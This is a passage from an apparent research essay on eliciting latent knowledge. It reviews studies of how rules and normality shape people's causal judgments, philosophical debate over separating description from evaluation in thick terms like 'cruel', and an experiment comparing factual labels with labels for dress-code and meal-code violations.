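Suppose the professor may take pens and both acts come to mind easily, each with a value of 0.9. Each person then scores 1 − 0.9 + 0.81 = 0.91. Now suppose a rule forbids professors to take pens and lowers the professor's value to 0.2. In 100 imagined versions, the professor leaves the pens alone 80 times, and the shortage disappears every time. In the other 20, he takes a pen, and the assistant also takes one in 18 of them, which produces the shortage. The professor therefore has 98 positive checks and a score of 0.98. For the assistant, only 10 versions test whether his act was necessary, and all 10 are positive. In the other 90, the assistant takes a pen, but the professor also takes one in only 18, so the assistant has 28 positive checks and a score of 0.28.

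When the department forbids the professor to take pens, his score rises by only 0.07, while the assistant's falls by 0.63, even though the assistant's behaviour and permissions haven't changed. Experiments show an effect in this direction. In one that Icard and colleagues describe, Alex wins a game only if a coin comes up heads and two dice total more than a certain number. People were more inclined to say that Alex won because of the coin when that number was 2, which is easy to beat, than when it was 11. Using the actual odds, the formula gives the coin a strength of 0.99 when the number is 2 and 0.51 when it is 11.

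Sometimes either cause would have been enough. Suppose the receptionist had a problem whenever even one pen was missing. Removing the professor's act alone would no longer prevent the problem, so the necessity check always fails, while the sufficiency check always succeeds. The formula becomes:

strength(C) = P(C)

The professor who breaks the rule is now *less* of a cause than the assistant:

| | Professor's strength | Assistant's strength |
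|---|---|---|
| Shortage requires both, both may take pens | 0.91 | 0.91 |
| Shortage requires both, professor may not | 0.98 | 0.28 |
| Either is enough, both may take pens | 0.90 | 0.90 |
| Either is enough, professor may not | 0.20 | 0.90 |

The reversal matters for ELK because it rules out a simple way to clean up labels. A developer who thought disapproval inflates causal judgments might subtract a fixed amount from every rating of a rule-breaker. If the formula is roughly right, this correction would make the labels worse whenever either cause alone was enough to produce the outcome.

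Calling the professor the cause also has a plausible purpose that involves no blame. *A Communication-First Account of Explanation* (2025) considers a speaker, Alice, who can mention one of two causes to a listener, Bob, who doesn't know exactly how the situation works. The paper models Bob as playing a simple game in which he manipulates the causes. Alice should mention the rarer cause if the outcome required both, and the more common one if either was enough. This derivation concerns how common events are and doesn't mention rules, but it suggests that "the professor caused it" may be partly advice about what to change. If so, the best answer depends on who is asking.

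### How well the formula fits

Icard and colleagues tested the reversal with 426 people. Each read one of four stories about Suzy, who always follows the rules, and Billy, who follows them in some versions and breaks them in others. In one story, a motion detector goes off when it senses people in a room that Billy isn't supposed to be in. The others involve a bridge collapse, a computer network and a car battery. Participants rated from 1 to 7 how much they agreed that Billy caused the outcome. A second experiment, with 370 people and new stories, replaced broken rules with improbable events.

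| Average rating of the varied cause | Normal | Abnormal | Change |
|---|---|---|---|
| Rules, outcome requires both | 3.37 | 5.61 | +2.24 |
| Rules, either is enough | 4.18 | 3.25 | −0.93 |
| Probability, outcome requires both | 4.58 | 5.58 | +1.00 |
| Probability, either is enough | 4.67 | 3.89 | −0.78 |

All four changes go in the predicted direction. The most surprising is the fall in the second row, which is hard to explain if blame alone drives causal judgments, because the person who does something wrong seems to have caused less.

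The paper tests only the direction of changes in ratings, and their sizes fit the predictions less well. If ratings rise in proportion to strength, then when either cause is enough, a given drop in P(C) should lower the rating at least as much as the same drop raises it when both causes are needed. (The fall equals the drop in P(C), while the rise equals that drop multiplied by 1 − P(A), which is never more than 1.) In people's ratings, the rise was larger than the fall, especially in the stories about rules.

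Blame may explain some of this mismatch. If people add a little to the rating of anyone they disapprove of, the rise will be larger and the fall smaller, but only where someone has broken a rule. The mismatch is much larger for rules than for probabilities, although the two experiments used different stories. The car battery story, which has a good outcome, also supports this explanation, because breaking the rule raised Billy's rating less there than in the other stories where the outcome required both people. Icard and colleagues suggest that people may be reluctant to give a wrongdoer credit. Both processes could be at work, in which case a label would reflect both.

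A different formula may also do better. Quillien (2020) developed a rival measure and found that it matched an existing set of graded causal judgments more closely than other known models. Konuk, Quillien and Mascarenhas explain in *Plural Causes* (2026) that, in simple cases, this measure is the correlation between the cause and the outcome across the alternatives that people imagine. The alternatives can also be kept close to what actually happened, but the calculation here omits this for simplicity. With the same values as before, forbidding the professor to take pens raises his score from 0.69 to 0.94 when the shortage requires both people, and lowers it from 0.30 to 0.15 when either is enough. The rise is now larger than the fall, as in the data. But this measure also gives the permitted professor a much higher score when the shortage requires both people (0.69) than when either is enough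 (0.30), whereas people rated the rule-following Billy lower in the first kind of story.

The original formula implies that breaking a norm matters more when the other person has broken one too, and experiments support this. If the assistant's value is 0.9, lowering the professor's value from 0.9 to 0.2 adds 0.07 to the professor's score. If the assistant's value is 0.2, the same change adds 0.56. Gill, Kominsky and colleagues (2022), in *An interaction effect of norm violations on causal judgment*, found this pattern in a study of moral norms with 1,000 people. They found it again with 3,000 people and norms of proper functioning, which concern how something such as a machine part is supposed to work. Nobody seriously blames a machine part, so the second result is easier to explain by what people imagine than by a wish to punish.

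None of these experiments shows that people imagine alternatives at random and count the results. Icard and colleagues accept this and point out that the formula would work equally well if P(C) were just a measure of how normal C is. A reporter that used the formula would still need that measure, which the causal model doesn't contain.

### Putting normality in its own part of the model

Joseph Halpern and Hitchcock proposed in 2015 pairing the causal model with a separate ranking of possible worlds from more to less normal. A world here is a complete list of values for the variables. The ranking need not compare every pair of worlds.

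We grade a cause by how normal its witness is, where a witness is a world that shows the outcome depending on that cause. The witness for the professor is the world in which he leaves the pens alone, the assistant takes one, and there is no shortage. The witness for the assistant is the world in which the assistant leaves them alone and the professor takes one. The professor ranks as the better cause because nobody breaks the rule in the first world, which makes it more normal than the second, where he does. If the department lets everyone take pens, the two worlds are equally normal and neither person ranks higher.

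This is the clearest formal decomposition of "cause" for ELK. The equation for the shortage is descriptive, and people who disagree about the rule can still agree on the equation. The norm enters only through the ranking. An itemised report could therefore give the equation and the ranking separately.

The decomposition has limits. Values can affect the choice of variables, just as they affect which facts a reporter mentions. The proposal also doesn't produce the reversal. When either act alone is enough to cause the shortage, we can show that the shortage depended on one person's act only by removing the other's as well. Both people then have the same witness, a world in which nobody takes a pen, so the ranking can't distinguish between them.

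Peter Menzies used normality differently in a commentary on Knobe's 2010 article. He agreed that moral considerations are part of people's competence with causes but rejected Knobe's explanation of their role. For Menzies, a cause is something that makes a difference to the normal course of events. In the pen story, the normal course is that the assistant takes a pen and the professor doesn't, so there is no shortage. The professor's act makes a difference because it produces a shortage. The assistant's act doesn't, because if the professor takes no pen, there is no shortage whether or not the assistant takes one.

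The same reasoning seems to give the reversal. If one missing pen is enough to cause a problem, the normal course already includes the problem, because the assistant takes a pen. The professor's act then adds nothing, while removing the assistant's act would prevent the problem. Menzies's account and the sampling formula therefore agree on all these cases, but a reporter would need a number for each act to use the formula and a description of how things normally go to use Menzies's account.

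### Can normality itself be split?

A reporter that outputs the ranking separately still has to specify the kind of ranking, because "normal" can mean common or permitted. Icard and colleagues treat the two as a single notion of normality, since both kinds of abnormality shift causal judgments in the same directions. They leave open how people combine them.

Splitting the ranking is easy when only one kind of normality varies. In the original pen story, professors and assistants both usually take pens, so a ranking by frequency gives no reason to favour either witness, but a ranking by permission favours the professor's witness. A reporter could give both rankings, and a user could see that only the rule singles out the professor.

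The difficulty comes when the rankings conflict, as in an experiment by Craig Roxborough and Jill Cumby. In their scenario, assistants are allowed to take pens but never do, while professors always take them even though they aren't allowed to. People tended to say that the professor caused the problem and the assistant didn't, so permission mattered more than frequency.

Suppose, using invented numbers, that the professor's act scores 0.9 for frequency and 0.1 for permission, and the assistant's scores 0.1 and 0.9. If people weigh frequency and permission equally, both acts have a normality of 0.5 and the two people tie. In the sampling formula for outcomes that require both causes, the person whose act is less normal always scores higher, by the difference between the two normalities. (The earlier scores of 0.98 and 0.28 differ by 0.7, as do the normalities of 0.9 and 0.2.) So anyone who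 picks the professor gives permission more than half of the weight. The experiment doesn't reveal the exact weight, or whether it would be the same for a bridge or a car. Without knowing the weight, a reporter can list the two kinds of normality but can't combine them into the answer that people endorse.

Sytsma doubts that frequency and permission should be treated as one kind of normality. In *Causation, Responsibility, and Typicality* (2022), Sytsma predicted that people's causal judgments would follow a very different pattern when someone does something unusual than when someone breaks a rule, and reports evidence for this. Icard and colleagues, however, found similar patterns for the two. If Sytsma is right about people's actions, a reporter that used a single score for normality would sometimes be wrong, and it would need to keep the two kinds apart even to predict what people will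 answer.

Whether an act is permitted also depends on whose rules count. Anyone can look up a department's policy on pens, but other norms are matters of conviction. Icard and colleagues cite a study of abortion and euthanasia in which people with opposite moral views also gave opposite answers about what someone had caused. As with "intentionally", a reporter's answers could then depend on who labelled its training data.

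### "Caused" as "is accountable for"

All the accounts so far assume that people are answering a question about causes. Jana Samland and Michael Waldmann think many are answering one about accountability instead. On their view, "Did the professor cause the problem?" can mean "Did his act help bring it about?" or "Should he answer for it?", and people are more likely to read it the second way when the story involves a broken rule. Those who name only the professor as the cause may still know that the assistant contributed just as much.

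Their experiments suggest that the answers depend on whether the person broke the rule, knew about it and acted intentionally. Knowledge matters a great deal to whether someone is accountable, but it doesn't affect how many pens are on the desk. Lara Kirfel and Jonathan Phillips likewise found that people who break a norm unknowingly aren't seen as more of a cause than people who follow it. They explain this without treating "caused" as ambiguous. On their account, a professor who has never heard of the rule doesn't seem to be acting abnormally, so readers don't imagine him leaving the pens alone. The evidence about knowledge therefore fits both explanations.

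The reversal is harder to fit with the accountability reading. When either person's presence is enough to set off the motion detector, it would have gone off without Billy whether or not he was supposed to be there. That might excuse him, but it would excuse him equally in both cases, so it can't explain why he gets a *lower* rating when he breaks the rule.

Sytsma also connects "cause" with responsibility, but thinks that people understand the question correctly. On this view, the ordinary concept of causing is partly normative, much like the concept of being responsible, and people apply it properly when they single out the professor. *The Responsibility Account* (Sytsma, 2021) compares the rival explanations by how widely each predicts the effect will appear.

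How developers should fix a reporter's training depends on which view is right. If "caused" is ambiguous, they can ask labellers separately whether the professor's act contributed to the problem and whether he is accountable for it, and the answers to the first question should contain little moral judgment. If Sytsma is right, both questions are still worth asking, but neither is the same as the user's question about who caused the problem, because responsibility is already part of what "caused" means.

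### Rules that have nothing to do with the accident

If Sytsma is right that people properly apply a concept of responsibility, a broken rule should affect their answers only when it bears on responsibility for the outcome. Güver and Kneer (2025) tested this in *Causation, Norms, and Cognitive Bias*, using rules that have no bearing on that responsibility.

In their first story, based on a real criminal case, Mark is smoking at a music festival when Lauren, who runs the stage effects, sprays coloured powder over the crowd. Neither knows that the powder can burn. It touches Mark's cigarette, catches fire and injures several people. In one version, there is no relevant rule. In another, the festival forbids smoking. In a third, it forbids people to be topless, and Mark comes in his underwear. In the last, the organisers ask everyone to wear a green cap to break a world record, and Mark decides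 not to.

In a second story, Mark leaves rubbish bags outside his building. Sparks from a construction worker's saw set them alight, and the building catches fire. Here the rule might forbid leaving things near the entrance, require blue bags instead of grey ones, or require tying the bags with a special sailor's knot.

Some people read a single version. Others saw the version without a rule next to a version with one, and rated both. The table gives the increase in ratings that Mark caused the injuries, compared with the version that had no rule, in standard deviations:

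| Rule that Mark breaks | Festival, one version | Festival, side by side | Rubbish, one version | Rubbish, side by side |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Relevant (no smoking, clear entrance) | 1.01 | 0.70 | 1.85 | 0.79 |
| Sensible but unrelated (clothing, bag colour) | 0.63 | 0.09 | 1.08 | 0.40 |
| Silly (green cap, sailor's knot) | 0.45 | −0.04 | 0.89 | 0.13 |

Mark seemed more of a cause when he wasn't wearing a green cap, at least to people who read only that version. This is a problem for Sytsma's account and for explanations based on what people imagine. Someone who pictures Mark in a green cap should see that the cigarette would still have lit the powder.

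Güver and Kneer checked whether readers thought the rule-breaking Mark knew about the danger or wanted people to get hurt. In most comparisons, they found no difference large enough to matter, and these beliefs did not explain the causal ratings. In two further experiments, they tested whether the fire seemed more foreseeable when Mark broke a rule. It did to readers who already knew the fire had happened, but this difference could not explain the effect on causal ratings once Güver and Kneer allowed for hindsight. In a statistical analysis of the earlier experiments, ratings of blame accounted for the whole effect. They conclude that the silly rules, at least, influence causal judgments through bias.

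The side-by-side results are the most useful for ELK, because they come close to showing whether people take an answer back once they notice what influenced it. For the silly rules, around four in five people gave Mark the same causal rating in both versions. For the relevant rules, roughly two in three people in the festival story and three in five in the rubbish story still rated him differently in the two versions. This suggests that some of the effect of rules on causal ratings is an error by people's own standards, and that some of it may be part of what "cause" means. Güver and Kneer note that a defender of the bias account could call the remaining effect a stubborn illusion, since some biases persist even when people notice them.

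The comparison is an imperfect test of reflection, because everyone read the version without a rule first, and people who see two nearly identical stories may give matching answers just to look consistent. It is still an easy way to improve a labelling procedure. If labellers see pairs of scenes that differ in one rule, most of them will ignore a green cap, and the rules that still change their answers will be visible in the data.

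### Naming both people

In nearly all these experiments, people judge one cause at a time. Konuk and colleagues asked about several causes together, as in the claim that "the dryness of the season and the strength of the wind" caused a fire to spread. They treat such a combination as a single variable that is 1 when all its parts happen and 0 otherwise, and apply the existing formulas to it.

In the pen story, the shortage happens exactly when both people take a pen, so the combined cause is always necessary and sufficient. Its strength is 1 in the sampling formula, and its correlation with the shortage is also 1. Neither number changes when the department changes its rule. At least according to these two models, then, "The professor and the assistant caused the shortage by each taking a pen" is an answer about causes that contains no judgment about who was allowed to take pens.

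This works only because the combination includes everything in the model that the shortage depended on. In an example from Konuk and colleagues, a person gets a stomachache after eating at least two of three things: cheese, chocolate cake and blueberry pie. Someone who has eaten all three could name any pair as the cause, and how normal each food is for that person again affects which pair seems best. In their experiments, people's judgments about combined causes depended on how probable the events were and weren't simply the sum of their judgments about the parts. Some patterns, particularly for negative outcomes, didn't fit any existing theory.

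A reporter can rarely list every cause outside a three-variable model. The pen shortage also required an important message and a desk with no spare pen in the drawer. A reporter that leaves some of these out is selecting causes again, and users should know how it selected them. For the pens, an itemised report might read: "The professor and the assistant each took a pen. If either had not, the receptionist would have had one for the message. Professors and assistants both often take pens. The department allows assistants to take them but forbids professors to. People who judge causes by that rule usually say that the professor caused the shortage."

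Its second sentence covers most of the meaning of "caused" and is equally true of both people. A more familiar verb could make the answer depend on the rule again, as "decided" could for the chairman. In *The Pervasive Impact of Ignorance*, Kirfel and Phillips (2022) list other judgments that norms affect, including whether someone *made* an outcome happen or only *allowed* it.

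## "Cruel": whether description and evaluation can be pulled apart

An itemised report about the guard, the chairman or the pens can begin with the facts, because people can describe what happened without using "caused" or "intentionally". Some philosophers think "cruel" is different because no value-free description fits all and only the acts people call cruel. If they are right, a reporter could not replace the word with a description and a separate standard.

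"Cruel" is a thick term, a word that seems to both describe and evaluate. Bernard Williams introduced the label in 1985. Calling an act "selfish", for example, evaluates it and also tells a listener that someone put their own interests ahead of other people's. Philosophers call "good", "bad", "right" and "wrong" thin, because calling an act "bad" evaluates it but tells a listener almost nothing about what happened. The Stanford Encyclopedia of Philosophy's *Thick Ethical Concepts*, which Pekka Väyrynen revised in 2025, lists "generous", "tactful" and "boorish" as other thick terms.

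"Courageous" and "reckless" both describe someone willing to take risks, but the first expresses approval and the second disapproval. Pairs like this suggest that thick terms have two parts, as separabilists believe. In the simplest version of this view, which R. M. Hare and Charles Stevenson defended, a thick term is an ordinary description with approval or disapproval added. Inseparabilists such as Williams and Hilary Putnam reply that description and evaluation are fused and that no analysis can separate them.

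### The outsider

The best-known case for inseparability comes from John McDowell, and philosophers call it the disentangling argument. Suppose that "cruel" means "causes deep suffering, and is bad for doing so". The argument then runs as follows:

1. If "cruel" divides in this way, the description alone settles which acts are cruel, and the evaluation only adds disapproval.
2. An outsider who knew the description, but had no idea what people have against cruelty, could therefore pick out cruel acts, including kinds that nobody had discussed before.
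3. No outsider could do this.
4. So "cruel" does not divide in this way.

McDowell grants that someone can predict how a community will use a word without sharing its values. The outsider in his argument has not even tried to make sense of those values. For ELK, this means that even if the argument succeeds, a reporter would need to represent what people object to in cruelty, but it wouldn't have to object to cruelty itself.

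An outsider who looked for pain, or for refusals, would misjudge which acts are cruel. Väyrynen's *Shapelessness in Context* quotes examples from Margaret Little. Kicking a dog, teasing a sensitive person and forgetting to invite someone to a party can all be cruel, while a spinal tap hurts but is not cruel. Simon Kirchin adds the example of an adult who refuses to share chocolate with a child. The refusal may be cruel, but it can be kind if the adult is worried about the child's teeth. Even then, sharing may be kinder if someone has just hurt the child's feelings.

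McDowell suggests that cruel acts may have nothing in common except that they are cruel. Philosophers call this shapelessness. Something similar happens with non-moral words. McNaughton and Rawling, in *Naturalism and Normativity*, point out that tin openers are physical objects but that physics has no way of grouping them. A physicist who had completely described every object in a kitchen would still need to know what people do with tins to tell which ones were tin openers.

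Roberts (2011), in *Shapelessness and the Thick*, notes that McDowell was writing about evaluation in general, including words like "good", and that later philosophers turned his remarks into an argument about thick terms. The change matters because the later argument depends on the assumption that a separabilist's definition must take a certain form.

### Letting the evaluation choose

Elstein and Hurka (2009), in *From thick to thin*, argue that the descriptive and evaluative parts of the meaning of words like "cruel" can be separated, while accepting that nobody can apply such words correctly without making evaluations. They reject the assumption that the descriptive part of a definition must settle every case by itself.

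Their simplest example is "distributively just". On their analysis, a distribution is just if it is good because of certain properties it has as a distribution, but the definition doesn't specify which properties. If one person thinks equal shares make a distribution good and another thinks shares should match people's merits, they mean the same thing by "just" but disagree about what is good. The definition consists of a description and the thin word "good", but an outsider who knew only the description would know only that "just" applies to distributions.

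"Selfish" can work in the same way. A strict impartialist will call it selfish to choose 10 units of happiness for yourself over 11 for other people. Someone who thinks people may favour themselves a little will disagree, but will still call it selfish to choose 10 over 1,000. Both are describing how people weigh their own happiness against everyone else's, but how much self-favouring they count as selfish depends on their values.

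For "cruel", Elstein and Hurka respond to two cases from Putnam. Before anaesthesia, surgeons caused terrible pain but were not normally cruel. And someone who leads a talented young person into debauchery to stop them from developing their gift may be extremely cruel, even if the victim never feels pain. Elstein and Hurka exclude the surgeons by requiring that a cruel person want the pain or be indifferent to it. They include the second case by replacing "pain" with "evil". An act is then cruel, roughly, if it is bad because it causes some evil out of desire for that evil or indifference to it. They call "evil" an embedded evaluation. It evaluates what happens to the victim, while "bad" evaluates the act.

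This analysis seems too broad as it stands. The chairman harmed the environment with complete indifference, yet few people would call him cruel to it. But Elstein and Hurka offer their analyses only as sketches, and this one already suggests what an itemised report should contain. The descriptive findings are what the victim lost and what the other person wanted. The standard determines whether the loss counts as an evil, and whether wanting it or being indifferent to it makes the act bad.

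Simon Blackburn also keeps description and evaluation separate, but leaves the evaluation out of the word's meaning. His example, as Roberts explains it, is people who despise fatness and say "fat" with a sneer. They sneer only at fat people, but they may not sneer at Luciano Pavarotti, because they admire him so much in other ways. An outsider who knew only who was fat would wrongly expect them to sneer at him, even though the description and the attitude are plainly separate.

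Roberts concludes that the disentangling argument defeats only definitions whose descriptive part covers exactly the same cases as the thick term. To disagree with all separabilists, inseparabilists must also claim that calling an act tactful is an evaluation in its own right, not a way of calling the act good. This further dispute matters less for ELK, because a reporter that had learned only the descriptive part of "cruel" would misapply the word whether or not its meaning includes "bad".

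Blackburn also has a practical reason for separating description from evaluation. He thinks that people who call adult women "cute" are admiring an infantile, unthreatening appearance. To object, a critic has to be able to identify what the word describes and deny that it deserves admiration. Inseparabilists can reply that a thick term still implies a rough description, which is enough for the critic to make this objection. Users of an itemised report would be in the critic's position, since they need to see what happened before they can reject the standard.

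### Can speakers take the evaluation back?

Väyrynen agrees with Blackburn that the evaluation is not part of a thick term's meaning and explains in more detail how speakers convey it. When people call a show lewd, their main point is usually that it is a certain kind of show. They take it for granted that such shows are bad, and listeners understand this because they know that most people who use the word think so. The evaluation becomes a topic of conversation only when someone challenges it.

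The evidence comes mainly from words that carry values some people reject. Someone who sees nothing good in sexual restraint will be reluctant to say "Isolde is chaste", to say that she isn't, or even to ask whether she is. If approval were just part of what the sentence asserts, denying the sentence or turning it into a question should remove it. Speakers can also set the evaluation aside. In an example from Matti Eklund, someone says that a carnival was fun but not lewd, and hopes that it will be lewd next year, clearly without hoping for a worse carnival.

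Willemsen and Reuter (2021), in *Separating the evaluative from the descriptive*, ran the first experiment on whether speakers can withdraw the evaluation. They analysed answers from the 779 of 868 recruits who passed a training round. Participants read a statement in which a speaker, Sally, conveyed something and then took it back, such as "Amy is rude, but by that I am not saying something negative about Amy." They rated from 1 to 9 whether Sally contradicted herself.

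For comparison, other participants read sentences in which Sally took back either a hint or part of a word's meaning. People who hear that Zoe ate some of the cookies usually assume that she didn't eat them all, but the speaker can easily add that she may have. By contrast, nobody can sensibly call something a couch and then decline to say that it is furniture.

| What Sally takes back | Average contradiction rating |
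|---|---|
| A hint that depends on the situation | 2.70 |
| A hint that a word usually carries, such as "some" for "not all" | 3.04 |
| Praise, after a positive thick term | 5.98 (behaviour), 6.22 (character) |
| Criticism, after a negative thick term | 7.29 (behaviour), 7.21 (character) |
| Part of a word's meaning | 7.33 |

"Cruel" had the highest rating of the twelve thick terms, at 8.05 for behaviour and 7.88 for character. The rating for the couch was 8.07. "Honest" had the lowest, at 5.12 and 5.57.

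These results count strongly against the idea that the criticism in "cruel" is an ordinary hint. Willemsen and Reuter think the results favour the view that evaluation is part of the meaning, but acknowledge that speakers may convey it by other means that are also hard to cancel. Väyrynen objects that people can fail to take back an evaluation directly but still do so indirectly, as the speaker at the carnival does. The two sides also rely on different words. Willemsen and Reuter left out terms from religion and sexual morality because many people reject the values behind them, while Väyrynen's clearest examples are "chaste" and "lewd".

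The difference between positive and negative terms complicates the results. Willemsen and Reuter suggest that people may be stricter about negative words because a misunderstood criticism can damage someone's reputation. If so, part of the high rating for "cruel" reflects disapproval of Sally, and moral judgment has affected an answer about logic, as it affects answers about causes. *Evaluative Deflation Social Expectations and the Zone of Moral Indifference* (Willemsen, Baumgartner and colleagues, 2024) proposes instead that positive terms have two uses, one of which lets a speaker call someone friendly and convincingly stay neutral.

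None of this shows that the description in "cruel" can't be separated from the evaluation. It is contradictory to call a man a bachelor and deny that he is unmarried, but "bachelor" still divides into "unmarried" and "man". The ratings do suggest a practical limit on what a reporter can say. If it called an act cruel and added that it meant no criticism, most users would probably think it had contradicted itself, so it would have to avoid the word to leave the criticism out.

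### From the full state to "cruel"

None of these philosophers discusses ELK, so any conclusion about a reporter is an extrapolation from their arguments. McDowell's argument does not challenge supervenience, the principle that two cases cannot differ in value unless they also differ in some descriptive respect. If two acts match in every descriptive detail, including the motives and everything about the victims, then either both are cruel or neither is.

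Jackson, Pettit and Smith (2000), in *Ethical Particularism and Patterns*, give an example of how moral judgments change with new descriptive information. We hear that someone broke a promise and judge the act wrong. Then we learn that breaking it saved a life, and judge the act right. Then we learn that many more people died as a result, and judge it wrong again.

Let s be a complete description of a situation, including people's motives and any rules in force. If supervenience holds, a given act can't be cruel in one situation and not cruel in another when both have the same s. There is therefore a function f that gives the correct answer, "cruel" or "not cruel", for that act in every possible s. The guard's story is consistent with this because its two versions have the same d but different s, since only s includes the guard's instructions.

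A reporter has access only to the predictor's state, not to the world. Suppose a supervisor makes a guard stand outside all night, either to humiliate him or because the alarm is broken. If the predictor's state is the same in both cases, no function of that state can correctly classify both acts as cruel or not. But if the state captures every descriptive difference that matters, some function of it can.

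Frank Jackson drew a stronger conclusion from supervenience, that every ethical property belongs to exactly the same things as some descriptive property. Williamson (2001), in *Ethics, supervenience and Ramsey sentences*, objected that this follows only from stronger and more doubtful versions of the principle. The mapping from situations to answers doesn't need those versions, because it takes the whole situation as input and could be just an enormous list of situations with an answer beside each.

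A developer can know that such a list exists without knowing what is on it. Suppose, very unrealistically, that 30 yes-or-no facts describe a situation completely, so that there are 2³⁰ possible situations, or about 1.07 billion. If people label a million of them, more than a billion remain, and supervenience allows either answer for each. That leaves 2 to the power of 1,072,741,824 functions that fit every label. Training will produce one of these, depending on which kinds of pattern the network learns most easily.

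The same calculation applies to "horse", so this conclusion doesn't depend on the disentangling argument. Väyrynen makes a related point against those who think that shapelessness reveals something special about values. Philosophers have had trouble defining "horse" or "red" in other terms, and specifying what counts as "painful" also seems to require understanding the word. Yet image classifiers learn to recognise horses from labelled photographs without a definition, so the lack of a definition for "cruel" does not by itself stop a reporter from learning to apply the word.

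The argument supports, but does not prove, the claim that "cruel" has no short value-free definition, or at least none that someone could use without understanding what is wrong with cruelty. Väyrynen found no positive argument for shapelessness in the literature, and the strongest conclusion he had seen anyone defend was that it might be true for all we know. Jackson, Pettit and Smith argue that moral language does follow descriptive patterns, and *Shapelessness and predication supervenience* (2013) gives a limited defence of shapelessness against them. A pattern could also exist without being part of the word's meaning. For example, people used "water" competently long before anyone discovered that water is H₂O.

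Whether there is a hidden pattern could matter a great deal for how a reporter handles new cases. Elstein and Hurka think that all and only the cruel acts share some descriptive property, even though the meaning of "cruel" doesn't specify it. Roberts explains that an outsider could then find the pattern in principle, but would be very unlikely to. A large network might find it even if a person couldn't. If the inseparabilists are right, there is no pattern, and a reporter that relied on descriptive similarity would eventually make mistakes, perhaps by calling a new and painful medical procedure cruel.

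Such a reporter would do better with a representation of what people care about. The predictor may contain one if it has learned to predict how people react to each other. But to be a direct translator rather than a human simulator, the reporter would have to work out how people would judge the act if they had all the relevant information the predictor has.

### One act at a time

An itemised report about a particular act could work even if "cruel" is inseparable. Inseparabilists accept that some features of an act make it cruel. They deny that anyone can list in advance the features that will do so every time. A reporter could therefore state the features that matter in this case:

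"The supervisor imitated the guard's stammer in front of five colleagues. The guard had asked him twice to stop. The supervisor knew this upset the guard, and continued because the others laughed. People who think it is seriously wrong to hurt someone for amusement would call this cruel."

The report uses "imitated" instead of the more natural "mocked" because "mocked" may itself be a thick term. The first three sentences give a user who has never met these people most of what they need to judge the supervisor, whichever theory of "cruel" is correct.

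The theories differ over the last sentence. On Elstein and Hurka's account, it states part of a standard that the user can examine, reject or apply to another act. On the inseparabilist account, it is at best a rough guide to how people judge acts like this one. It would be little help with the case of the child and the chocolate, because nobody refused the chocolate for amusement. The reporter would have to evaluate that case separately, and it might be able to describe its standard only by identifying whose use of the word it was following.

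### Are "caused" and "intentionally" thick?

Eklund (2011) quotes an informal definition from Allan Gibbard, on which a thick term praises or condemns an action as having a certain property. "Caused" does not seem to fit this definition, because frost can cause a pipe to burst without anyone condemning the frost, and a nurse can cause a patient to recover. "Intentionally" doesn't fit it either, since people intentionally water their plants.

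Experiments on "caused" and "intentionally" suggest that neither word expresses condemnation. When either person alone could set off the motion detector, people rated Billy as *less* of a cause if he had broken a rule, which would be strange if "caused" expressed condemnation. Most people also said the chairman in Nazi Germany intentionally violated the racial identification law, although few of them can have meant this as criticism.

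Willemsen and Reuter mention causation and intentionality as non-normative concepts that moral judgments affect. They didn't test these words, but their method would be easy to extend to them. "The professor caused the shortage, but by that I am not saying something negative about him" sounds perfectly consistent to me. If participants agreed, "caused" would differ sharply from "cruel".

A speaker who uses "cruel" conveys an evaluation. An evaluation may also help determine whether a speaker uses "caused", but the listener may never learn of it. If the competence account is right, "caused" resembles a term that contains one of Elstein and Hurka's embedded evaluations but expresses no overall praise or blame.

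The evaluation behind "caused" should be easier to separate from the description than the one in "cruel", at least when the norm is a written rule. An outsider who didn't know the department's policy on pens could not predict that people would single out the professor as the cause. Once told the policy, they could predict this without knowing why the department wanted it. No single sentence would let an outsider predict what people call "cruel".

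The chairman's case is harder than the case of the pens. An outsider who learns that people count environmental harm against a plan can predict what they will say about this chairman. But the next chairman's plan may spoil a view or end a local tradition. To predict what people will say then, the outsider would need to know everything they count against a plan, and how strongly. Nobody has a complete list of these things, just as nobody has a complete list of the ways to be cruel. "Intentionally" can therefore be as hard to extend to new cases as a thick term, even though calling an act intentional neither praises nor condemns it.

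## Dress codes and school meals: labels for facts and labels for violations

Facts should be easiest to separate from standards when the rule is written down, as with the department's policy on pens. If a dress code forbids short skirts, a developer could ask people which photos show a short skirt and then apply the code to their answers. *Judging facts, judging norms* (Balagopalan, Madras and colleagues, 2023) found that this gives different results from asking people directly which photos violate the code.

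### Four invented codes

They wrote four codes, each of which forbids three features. A single feature is enough to break a code.

| Setting | Forbidden features |
|---|---|
| Clothing (office or school) | High skin exposure; text, graphics or images; short shorts or a short skirt |
| Meal (school) | High sugar content; a significant amount of fried food; less than a full serving of fruit and vegetables |
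| Pet (apartment building) | A dog that is large, is not well groomed or appears aggressive |
| Comment (online forum) | Negative remarks about race, religion or similar characteristics; threats; obscene language |

Each setting had 2,000 photos or comments. The researchers picked ones that arguably had at least one forbidden feature, and recruited labellers through Amazon Mechanical Turk, a website where people do small tasks for pay.

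For each object, 20 people who hadn't seen the code answered yes or no to whether each feature was present. If someone said yes to any of the three features, the researchers counted that as a violation. Another 20 people read the code, said whether the object violated it, and then marked the features that justified their answer. I call the first group's answers factual labels and the second group's answers violation labels.

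### People find fewer violations when they judge them directly

For each object, Balagopalan and colleagues compared the share of people in each group whose answers amounted to "violation". The shares differed by about 10 percentage points on average for clothing and comments, and by about 20 for meals and dogs. Some of this difference is chance, because two groups of 20 from the same population will differ by about 13 points on average if an object divides people evenly.

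The direction of the differences is better evidence, because by chance they would go down as often as up. Factual labels produced more violations in all four settings, by less than 8 points for clothing and comments and by 15 to 20 points for meals and dogs. The evidence about individual comments is weak, because only 3.5% of them received significantly different labels from the two groups, a share that chance alone could produce. The share was 37.8% for all meals and 63.3% for meals on which the factual labellers often disagreed with each other.

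The answers about features changed too. For 11 of the 12 features, fewer people said the feature was present when they were judging violations. This is the most worrying result for ELK, because it seems that a reporter could answer "Is this skirt short?" without knowing any dress code. But people who have just said that an outfit is acceptable have a reason to mark no forbidden features, so their answers about features aren't independent of that judgment.

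The labels may have differed because people who read the dress code pictured an office while the others pictured a party. To check, the researchers asked a third group about the features and told them the context, for example that the clothes were for an office or school, or that meals should be "healthy and wholesome". These labels still differed from the violation labels. For meals and dogs, they didn't differ significantly from the factual labels people gave without context.

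The answers about violations also stayed roughly the same in two smaller checks. In one, people said whether an object *complied* with the code, which makes it unlikely that they were just reluctant to answer "yes". In the other, they judged an object's features before judging whether it violated the code.

### What a model learns from each kind of label

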